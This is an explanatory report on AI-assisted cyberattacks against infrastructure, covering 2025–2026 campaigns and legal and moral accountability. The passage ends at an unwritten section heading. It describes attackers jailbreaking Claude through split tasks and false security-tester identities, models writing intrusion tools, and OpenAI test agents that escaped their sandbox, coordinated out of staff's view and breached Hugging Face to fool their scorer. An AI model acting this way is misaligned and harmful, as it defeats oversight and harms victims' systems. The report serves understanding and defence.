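# Cyberattacks, AI errors and weapons: how they combine into catastrophic harm and who is accountable

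## How a cyberattack or an AI error can become a catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, usually after learning from large amounts of data. Some do one narrow job, such as picking out vehicles in satellite photographs. Others are general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A growing number of these work as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools themselves. People can use any of these systems to do harm, and the systems also make mistakes.

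Most cyberattacks and AI errors injure nobody, but a few could cause catastrophic harm. Here, "catastrophic" means on the scale of dozens or more deaths, or billions of dollars in damage, from one event or campaign. The danger is greater when an attack or error affects a weapon, because the weapon can already kill.

### Office computers and the computers that run machinery

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to get into, alter or disable a computer system without its owner's permission. Security specialists sort attacks by what the owner loses. The attacker may read secret data (a loss of confidentiality), change data or programs so that nobody can rely on them (a loss of integrity), or stop the system from working (a loss of availability). One break-in can cause all three losses, and it often starts with a stolen password or a deceptive email.

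The physical harm a cyberattack can do depends mostly on which computers the attacker reaches. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes information technology (IT), which manages data, from operational technology (OT), which controls the physical world. Office systems for email, billing and customer records are IT, while the computers that run equipment such as pumps, valves and switches are OT. Staff can simply restart an office server that freezes, but restarting a controller in the middle of a chemical process may itself be dangerous.

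Engineers often picture a plant as a stack of layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, puts sensors and moving parts at the bottom. The next layer up is the industrial controllers (also called PLCs, for programmable logic controllers), small computers that directly operate the machinery. Above those are the screens and programs that staff use to supervise the plant, and the business network is at the top.

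An attacker who controls only the top layer can steal customer files or lock the billing system. To cause direct physical damage, such as overfilling a tank, the attacker has to reach the operational technology (OT) and send commands to the controllers, or trick the staff who do. The attacker may also need someone who knows which change would be dangerous in that particular plant and how to get past its safety mechanisms. Attacks that don't reach OT can still harm people indirectly. For example, a hospital that loses its patient records may treat people late or wrongly.

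Isolation used to protect these systems, but owners have connected them to office networks for convenience and remote access, and NIST warns that physical separation alone is no longer enough. Much of the equipment is also old, since OT components typically last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT. Many lack encryption or password protection. Operators cannot install security updates immediately because they must test them first and may have to schedule a shutdown weeks ahead.

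Companies are now adding AI to the same layers. According to CISA, some modern controllers already run small predictive models, for instance to spot anomalies or keep a process in a safe state, while large language models are mostly used on the business side. The agencies warn that a model's accuracy can drift as the plant changes and that false alarms can distract operators. They also warn that if a company gathers its sensor data in one place to train a model, an intruder who gets in could use that data to plan a more precise attack.

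### Misuse, attack and error

AI can contribute to a disaster in three basic ways: a person misuses it, a person attacks it, or it fails without anyone intending it to. According to SecurityWeek, CISA similarly divides AI risks to critical infrastructure into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in design and implementation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mainly distinguishes malicious use from malfunctions, and has a further category for society-wide effects such as lost jobs.

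*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a finer classification. It identifies six mechanisms of harm, based on more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses.

| Mechanism | What happens | An example from Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Autonomous weapons |
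| Misuse | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions | State-backed hackers used ChatGPT for deceptive emails |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker makes the system misbehave | Researchers showed that flaws in Tesla's autopilot could send a car into oncoming traffic |
| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions or gives biased results | Faulty face recognition led to wrongful arrests |
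| Failure of human oversight | People supervising the system do not catch its errors | Reviewers in Britain upheld a flood of false cheating alarms |
| Integration harm | The system works, but does damage in its setting | A gunshot detector in Chicago kept police so busy that they answered emergency calls more slowly |

Hoffmann's "harm by design" includes weapons that armies may lawfully use against enemy fighters, so the term doesn't necessarily imply wrongdoing. For a weapon, the useful question is whether the harm fell on the people it was meant for.

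As a check, Hoffmann sorted 200 random incidents from the database by mechanism. AI failures played a part in 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. These numbers are a poor guide to how common each mechanism is, because the database relies on press reports and in 48 cases Hoffmann could not tell misuse from harm by design. Mechanisms also overlap. A person may attack a chatbot's safeguards to misuse it, and a model may fail while its supervisor isn't paying attention. Many of the cases involved simple, single-purpose systems, so the danger is not limited to the most advanced models.

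A competent AI system can also make errors. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats intent and competence as separate questions. A model can fail at something people want, or succeed at something they do not want. An AI agent that skilfully breaks into the wrong company's network is an example of the second. The break-in is an error because nobody intended it, but better skills would make it worse.

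### Wrong information and wrong inference

An error can occur because a sound system was given wrong information or because a system drew the wrong conclusion from correct information. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, argues that people keep confusing the two in public debate. One of the article's examples is the February 2026 US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which a preliminary military investigation traced to an outdated database entry.

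Santoro's example of wrong inference is a system that correctly observes fighters using a civilian vehicle but then classes every similar vehicle as a target, which no human analyst would do.

Investigators can test whether the data or the model was at fault by asking whether a person with the same information would have reached the same conclusion. If so, the people to question are those who collected, checked and updated the data. If not, they are those who designed and tested the system and approved it for use. The answer also determines whether to correct false records or fix a model that generalises wildly, since doing one does not solve the other problem.

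I̶n̶ practice the line can blur.

A widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases at one Michigan hospital system. Santoro classes this as a case of bad information and blames incomplete and badly coded patient records. But such records are normal in hospitals, and a program that cannot handle them is arguably poorly designed. The test also holds the information fixed, whereas a careful person who doubts a record can look for another.

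An intruder can deliberately corrupt the data an AI system learns from or relies on, so that it gives wrong outputs. Specialists call this data poisoning. To the operator, a planted record may look identical to a neglected one.

### Why people accept a wrong answer

The usual safeguard is a person who checks the machine's output, but that person is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Hoffmann pairs this with anchoring, where people start from the machine's answer and stay close to it.

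In the British case in the table, a testing company used voice recognition to catch people who had sat an English test for somebody else, and two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, which alone should have stopped the process. Instead, the reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann infers the biases from this pattern, since nobody measured what the reviewers were thinking, but the result is hard to explain if they were checking independently.

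Complacency is a related problem. People are bad at staying alert when they watch a machine that is nearly always right and have nothing else to do. US road-safety investigators found many crashes in which a car's driver-assistance system handed back control less than a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in charge but with no time to react.

There is no reliable way to stop people from trusting a machine's advice too much. Explaining the machine's reasoning sometimes increases their misplaced trust. People who know more about AI can make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which also makes their decisions less accurate. Fear, like bias, can lead people to follow a machine's advice. Hoffmann describes American doctors who followed an opioid risk score because they were afraid of losing their licences.

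### Where these causes meet weapons

**The cyberattack is itself the weapon.** Suppose a gang wants to extort money from a city's water company. An AI agent helps it get from the office network to the controllers that add treatment chemicals, and the gang changes the dose. Hundreds of people fall ill before a laboratory detects the change. To do this, the attackers have to reach the controllers, understand the plant and defeat its safety checks. The company could stop them at any of these steps.

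**An error or intrusion misdirects an existing weapon.** Suppose an army's target list wrongly gives a hospital's coordinates as those of an ammunition depot. A planning program ranks the target highly, an officer with forty targets to review that afternoon approves it, and the missile hits the hospital. The result is the same whether a clerk mistyped the entry or an enemy hacker changed it. Others have already done the hard work of building the weapon and getting it ready to fire, so one bad record can be enough to cause the strike if nobody checks it properly.

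**AI helps someone obtain or use a weapon.** Suppose a small group without a chemist keeps failing to make a poison gas. A chatbot explains the group's mistake, and the group succeeds. The important quantity is uplift, which is how much the AI system adds to what the group could have done without it. If a library book would have given the same help, the uplift is small. Even with the chatbot's help, the group needs materials, equipment and a way to avoid the police.

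### How much harm counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, contains one of the few legal thresholds. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

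- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York first set its threshold at 100 or more people, then amended its law to match California's threshold of more than 50 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

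The conditions cover only frontier models, defined here as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They therefore exclude a small program that picks military targets, however many people it kills. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government. The cyberattack clause does not cover an attack that a human hacker closely directs, and ten separate incidents that each injure 20 people do not count as one catastrophe.

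The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, sets a far higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm need not come from a single incident, and economic damage covers more than property damage, but 500 deaths from an attack would not be enough on their own. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards also address lesser harms, and says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention.

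Other definitions differ even more. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophe. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes catastrophe by consequences that are widespread and hard to reverse, without giving a number, and excludes military AI from its scope. People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe may therefore be talking about events of very different sizes.

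### Cause, blame, liability and explanation

"Who is responsible?" can also mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish between causing something, having a role with duties attached, being legally liable and being morally responsible. The invented hospital strike shows why these distinctions matter.

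The broadest sense of responsibility is causing the harm. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The false coordinates, the planning program and the officer's approval all qualify. A machine can therefore be a cause, and a harm usually has many causes.

Blame depends on what people knew and what they could control, not only on whether they helped cause the harm. The clerk who mistyped the coordinates helped cause the deaths, but may deserve little blame if the army had promised that somebody would check every entry. An institution can be blamed, but on Porter and colleagues' account the program cannot, because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

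Legal liability means that a court can order someone to pay compensation or can punish them. Someone can be liable without being personally to blame. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) points to an exception: a party that did not contribute to the harm can be vicariously responsible for what another did, as employers often are for their employees. AI systems are not legal persons, so only a human or an organisation can be liable, and in some cases nobody may be.

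Finally, someone may have to explain what happened. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and machines, uses a scheme that classes this duty as part of moral responsibility. The duty can also come with a job. An officer who approved a strike may have to account for it to an inquiry that then finds no fault, and an AI company may have to report an incident before anyone knows who was to blame. A person can also be plainly at fault and never have to explain anything, because the records are secret or no one has the power to make them.

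## AI models used to attack governments and water utilities, 2025–2026

Hackers relied heavily on AI models in three campaigns that became public between November 2025 and August 2026. In the first, the hackers stole data from companies and governments. In the second, an intruder at a Mexican water utility tried and failed to get from the office network to the control systems. In the third, unidentified hackers reached industrial controllers in the United States, apparently to study them and prepare for later attacks. Nobody has reported physical damage from any of the three.

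In the summer and autumn of 2026, hackers with suspected links to Iran caused physical effects, first at American water utilities and then in French supermarkets. They mostly used simple methods, and investigators have not publicly confirmed that AI was involved.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

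The hackers had built a program around Claude that split each attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to separate copies of the model. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. This got around the model's training against harmful work until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

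Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At its busiest, the system carried out several operations per second, which no human team could do by hand.

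Anthropic worked out the percentage from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, so it measures how much of the activity ran without a person, not how much of the success was due to the model. Choosing a target, for example, takes a person very little time, but the attack can't happen without it.

The hackers also had to check Claude's work, because the model often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These were AI errors in the sense of the previous section, and they happened to help the victims.

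Several security specialists doubted some or all of the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why the model would obey attackers when it so often refuses other people, as TechRadar reported in *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card called the affair a "marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise", the digital traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruders have been in their networks. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told an alarmed US senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies lobbying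 for them.

Other researchers argued that AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, and that they automated attacks little better than decades-old hacking tools did. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* collects these objections.

Critics are still right that outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90% figure or the attribution to China, because only Anthropic saw the logs and outsiders lack the technical traces. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking. Anthropic's account partly answers Tentler's question, since the false identities and the small, innocent-looking jobs explain why Claude complied. Anthropic also agrees that the hackers mostly used ordinary, freely available tools, but it considers the use of a model to operate them new. The claim that agents cannot do multi-step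 work without a person has held up worst, partly because of what researchers then found in Mexico.

Over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It gave the group a code name but did not name any individual. The published reports mention no arrests, charges or lawsuits.

### The Mexican intrusions and the Monterrey water utility

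In late February 2026, researchers at the cybersecurity company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from an attack on the Mexican government. Since December, someone had broken into nine government bodies with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The victims included the federal tax authority, the National Electoral Institute and the state government of Jalisco, according to Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*.

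Gambit counted 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records among the stolen data (Live Science, *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*). Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the first number probably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died.

According to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*, about 75% of the commands the attacker ran remotely on the victims' computers came from AI-directed activity. This is similar to Anthropic's estimate for the Chinese campaign, but it measures something narrower. Outside researchers could examine the attacker's own material, so the evidence that AI models now do much of the work in a break-in no longer depends on an AI company's claims.

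Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine one of the intrusions, which targeted the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos's *AI in the Breach* describes the case using more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and run the hacking tools, and used the GPT models to process the collected data and write up the results in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines and 49 modules and was built on publicly known techniques. Claude kept improving the program as parts of it failed. It also turned a basic system for controlling hacked computers into a professional one within two days. Dragos estimates that the AI cut the time for such development from days or weeks to hours.

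The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the utility's industrial systems. Although nobody had asked it to look for industrial equipment, Claude recognised what the server was for and rated it a valuable target. Until then the attacker had been looking for data to steal, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about operational technology (OT).

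On the attacker's instructions, Claude then tried to get in. It studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None of them worked, so a reasonably good password was enough to stop the attack. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever got into the operational technology (OT). If one of the passwords had worked, the attacker would have reached a platform for monitoring and controlling the equipment, but would still have had to work out which change would do harm.

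Rahul Powar, who runs the security firm Red Sift, claimed in a statement quoted by WaterWorld that such tools are lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero" (*Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*). His claim is hard to reconcile with an attack that failed at a login page. Dragos is more cautious: it found no new industrial attack techniques in the material, and it says it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. For Dragos, the important change is that AI makes OT more visible to intruders who are already in the office network and gives defenders less time to catch them.

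Dragos sells software that monitors industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in advising that passwords and firewalls are no longer enough. Its warning against hype is more believable because it goes against that interest.

OpenAI said that it had banned the accounts involved, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. OpenAI stressed that the attacker had used other companies' models for the attack itself, and GPT-4.1 only to analyse and summarise data from the hacked systems. Security teams do the same kind of analysis for legitimate reasons, so providers find such misuse hard to recognise. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and researchers don't agree on whether it was one person or a small group. Prosecutors and the millions of people whose data was stolen therefore had no obvious defendant.

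### The August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, CISA, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency jointly warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, which are widely used in industry (*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The most frequent targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The defence industry also uses these controllers.

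The hackers looked for controllers left reachable from the internet, often with outdated software or default passwords. They used AI to write scripts that exploit these weaknesses, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. According to the NSA and its partners, AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such tools, and lets attackers adapt quickly when defenders respond. Owners may not know they are at risk, because an outside contractor may have set up the remote connection.

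Hackers can learn how a plant works by reading a controller's memory, and can change what the plant does by writing to it. The agencies list both among the hackers' activities, but interpret the writing as possible testing or preparation. They judge that the hackers are probably carrying out long-term reconnaissance so that they can later "cause operational effects against critical infrastructure". The advisory lists many possible consequences, from damaged equipment to safety accidents, but does not report that any had happened.

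This campaign therefore got further than the one in Monterrey, where the attacker never reached the OT. However, there is much less public evidence for this campaign. The advisory's main text does not explain how the agencies knew that AI had written the scripts, which model the hackers used or how many sites they entered.

The agencies did not attribute the activity to anyone, so there was no public suspect to charge or sue. They also did not name an AI company that could have banned the accounts. Several of the agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, which had not replied when *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) was published.

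Brian Proctor, chief executive of the industrial security company Frenos, told Greig that the activity was the first half of an attack, and that the second half "is cheap once the first half is done". Most of the evidence suggests that doing damage after getting inside a controller is harder than Proctor implies.

### The attacks on American water systems

About three weeks before the August advisory, a wave of attacks hit American water utilities. The advisory does not say that the same people were responsible for those attacks and the Siemens activity, which it describes as one part of a wider threat. The two are easy to confuse because both involved industrial controllers exposed to the internet, and the press often reported them together. In July federal agencies had also warned that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting controllers from several manufacturers, including Siemens.

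There is also no public finding that the water attackers used AI, and they do not seem to have needed it. According to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, a CNN report carried by 10News, the hacks were not complicated, because the attackers broke into vulnerable controllers that were connected to the internet.

Minnesota reported the first cases in late July 2026. CBS News reported in *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* that more than 30 community water systems had problems and some utilities had to run their equipment by hand. In the small city of Braham, the well that fills the water tower malfunctioned. Workers disconnected the faulty system, loaded a backup copy and restarted the plant in about an hour and a half. Nobody lost water because the tower holds about two days' supply. In South St.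 Paul, staff switched to manual operation and service continued normally.

The effects were worse in some other places. An FBI alert of 30 July covered incidents in at least seven states, and some of these incidents caused flooding and a loss of water pressure, according to Christopher Beth's Blaze Media column *What happens if the water stops flowing?* Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. Several utilities told residents to boil their water as a precaution. By 6 August, at least a dozen states had reported attacks (CBS News, *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*).

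Officials had no reports of contaminated water. In a memo that CNN obtained, Minnesota state investigators judged that the hackers had probably wanted to reduce the water pressure and so contaminate the supply. If so, they managed only to reduce the pressure, and only in some places. The safeguards that limited the harm were mostly low-tech: full water towers, equipment that people could run by hand, and staff who noticed that something was wrong. In Braham, staff noticed before the automatic alarm went off.

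That last protection can fail, because an operator whose screen falsely shows normal pressure has no reason to switch to manual control. Help Net Security reports that federal agencies had been tracking a group with suspected links to Iran since at least March 2026, and found that it had changed the data on operators' screens at some American facilities.

Investigators suspected Iran from the start because the United States had been at war with it since February, but they were also wary of a false flag, in which another attacker poses as Iranian. President Trump publicly doubted that Iran was involved and blamed the authorities in Minnesota. In November Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Congress that Iranian government hackers and pro-Iranian criminals had targeted American networks since the war began, focusing increasingly on sectors that include water and energy (Hindustan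 Times, *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*). Mullin was describing Iran's activity in general, and Beth pointed out the same month that investigators had not publicly tied Iran to every incident in July. Press coverage of the July attacks mentions no charges.

The Telegraph reported in August that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, without affecting the country's wider electricity supply. When Sabin (2026) summarised the case in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, it was still unclear what type of plant it was and which devices the hackers had reached.

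At the end of November, the security company Palo Alto Networks described a new campaign against water and energy companies in both countries by CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked group. The group was behind earlier attacks on American water utilities, according to *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026). It used to deface the computers that staff use to monitor a plant, but now it is sabotaging computers used for safety processes. These targets are more dangerous because safety systems are supposed to work even when everything else has failed.

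### Why intruders rarely break equipment

Thousands of industrial controllers are reachable from the internet, and many people would like to damage them, but serious damage is still rare. The usual explanation is that attackers lack process knowledge, meaning they don't know how a particular plant works or which changes would seriously damage it.

Help Net Security supports this argument with a review by the security company Kaspersky, which looked at about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most used ordinary phishing emails, hidden access programs and ransomware, and only a handful reached machinery. Kaspersky described many of the attempts to interfere with industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

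Internet traffic shows a similar pattern. Between September and November 2025, the network company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices, aimed at over 14,000 addresses in 70 countries. All attempts to change data came from a single machine. Sending a command to a controller has long been easy, so difficulty alone cannot explain why only one machine tried to change data.

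An attack on an Israeli food producer required no unusual hacking skills, but the intruder had to know that liquid would destroy the compressors in the refrigeration system, which are built to compress gas. The intruder changed valve settings so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The intruder also changed the password on the central controller, which locked the operators out. The replacement compressors did not match the originals, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

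ZionSiphon is a malicious program aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, apparently intended to raise chlorine levels and push water flow and pressure to the maximum. The security company Darktrace analyzed the program and found that an error in its check for the right target makes it delete itself before it does anything. The part that was supposed to tamper with the plant only adds some text to a file. Only the component that spreads the program on USB sticks works properly.

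Help Net Security attributes ZionSiphon's failure to its developers' poor understanding of water treatment, but this explanation is only partly convincing. The program deletes itself because of an ordinary programming mistake unrelated to water treatment. The nearly empty sabotage function is better evidence that the developers lacked this knowledge, although Darktrace may have been looking at an unfinished version. By contrast, the developers of sabotage programs such as fast16, covered in a later section, must have understood nuclear weapon design.

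On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, hackers overrode the temperature controls of commercial refrigerators at about 700 sites in France, most of them supermarkets. Temperatures reached 50 degrees Celsius for about six hours, and the supermarket chain Intermarché alone reported losses of tens of millions of euros in a day, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). At least 15 fires broke out. Despite the damage, experts thought the attack had been easy, and the firm behind many of the units said that several were obsolete or ran outdated software (The Straits Times, *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*).

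The need for process knowledge does little to stop attackers when the dangerous setting is obvious, the equipment accepts it, and hundreds of sites have similar devices. Anyone knows, for example, that a freezer should not be hot. Process knowledge is usually a stronger barrier at a water utility, because each has its own arrangement of pumps, tanks and chemicals, and the dangerous settings tend to be specific to the plant and hard to find. The French losses were far below the billion-dollar threshold in California's law, but they show that hackers can do a lot of damage by repeating a crude attack many times.

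A second wave in early November affected businesses in at least 11 European countries, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026). It also hit refrigerators at French blood banks. Staff had to move some of the blood to other cold stores, but the attack damaged no blood products.

French agencies blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for the October attack, citing the infrastructure used, similarities to the unit's other hacks and traces of Farsi. They also said that the unit hides behind invented activist groups, including CyberAv3ngers and Cyber Isnaad Front. Profero, which handled the response to the attack on the Israeli food producer, attributes that attack to Cyber Isnaad Front. If both attributions are correct, the people who sabotaged the French refrigerators had already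 practised on a refrigeration plant and gradually learned how such systems work. The published findings do not mention AI.

This is also the case in which a government went furthest in naming those it held responsible. The French report names three men and includes their photographs. The Korea Times reports that Paris prosecutors have opened a judicial investigation into the unit's leader and two deputies and are seeking international arrest warrants, and that the government wants European sanctions. Iran routinely denies carrying out such operations. The warrants would probably have little effect on anyone who stays in Iran. A later section discusses whether the Iranian state itself can be held legally accountable.

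AI could weaken the barrier by supplying the missing knowledge. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have had to buy a device or read its technical manuals before they could target it. A model can now do much of that reading. Kaspersky's researchers also worry that industrial firms are putting their technical problems into public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up there.

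In Monterrey, Claude recognised what a server was for, which is a useful early step. The person who destroyed the Israeli compressors knew what would break them, but the Monterrey attack failed long before Claude could show whether it could work out the same for a water system. Help Net Security therefore overstates what happened when it argues that Claude supplied exactly the knowledge whose absence had kept such attacks rare.

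### The Frenos tests of October 2026

In one study, Frenos, the company that Proctor runs, tried to measure how well AI models plan attacks on industrial systems. It tested ten models in nearly 17,000 trials. In 2,520 of these, the researchers gave a model an objective and information about a possible target, such as the software that monitors a water treatment process, and the model had to produce a complete attack plan.

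Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others, which the researchers considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use, the strongest foreign model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the strongest American model in 5.2%.

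Strangely, three supposedly leading models did worse than a free one. They may have been less capable at this task, or their safeguards may have made them refuse. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right or repeat the tests. The difference matters because a refusal protects a utility only until an attacker gets around it or uses another model.

The 90% figure also does not mean that these models could break into nine plants out of ten, because they wrote plans but did not carry them out. They started with information that a real attacker would first have to collect, and they faced no defenders. In Monterrey, Claude's plan was sensible enough, but it failed because none of the passwords worked. Frenos makes its money testing the security of industrial systems, so alarming results are good for its business.

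The tests may have underestimated the models. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple program to guide the models through their tasks, and that a better one might have improved the results. Even a failed attack by an unskilled attacker with a mediocre plan could interrupt an essential service, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands.

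## AI agents that broke into real computer systems during tests, 2026

In the campaigns described so far, people chose the targets. In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their own models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during safety tests, though nobody had told the models to do so. These break-ins were AI errors, no matter how skilful the hacking was.

Developers test how well a model can hack so that they know which safeguards it will need before release. They switch off the usual safeguards during these tests because they would learn little about the model's abilities if it refused to hack. This is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems, so it works in a sandbox, a set of computers that should be isolated from everything else.

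### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never planned to release, on a set of 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym. In each task an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve secret data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which are probably impossible.

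In May, agents in training that lacked a file they needed began leaving notes for each other in a software service they shared. By 26 May some had also found a way onto the internet. An internal OpenAI team noticed both at about that time. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the shared service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the notes or understand why communication between the agents mattered.

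By the end of the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them with the others.

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one server to having administrator access to several parts of the network. They copied four private code repositories and some private data, part of which they put in public datasets. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. One agent altered a private code repository, but the change never reached the live product.

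OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700. The research model accounted for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%, according to a summary of the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

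In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. METR's explanation fits better, because the agents already had the answers. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how the agents obtained the flags, so the attack gained them nothing.

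Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. It discovered that its own agents were responsible only because other agents had begun taking over one of its research clusters, which set off an alarm on 19 July. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role the next day.

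The known harm is the theft of data and credentials, and the work of cleaning up afterward. The agents also misused the accounts of customers at two other companies. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, and nobody has reported any physical damage.

### Anthropic's four incidents

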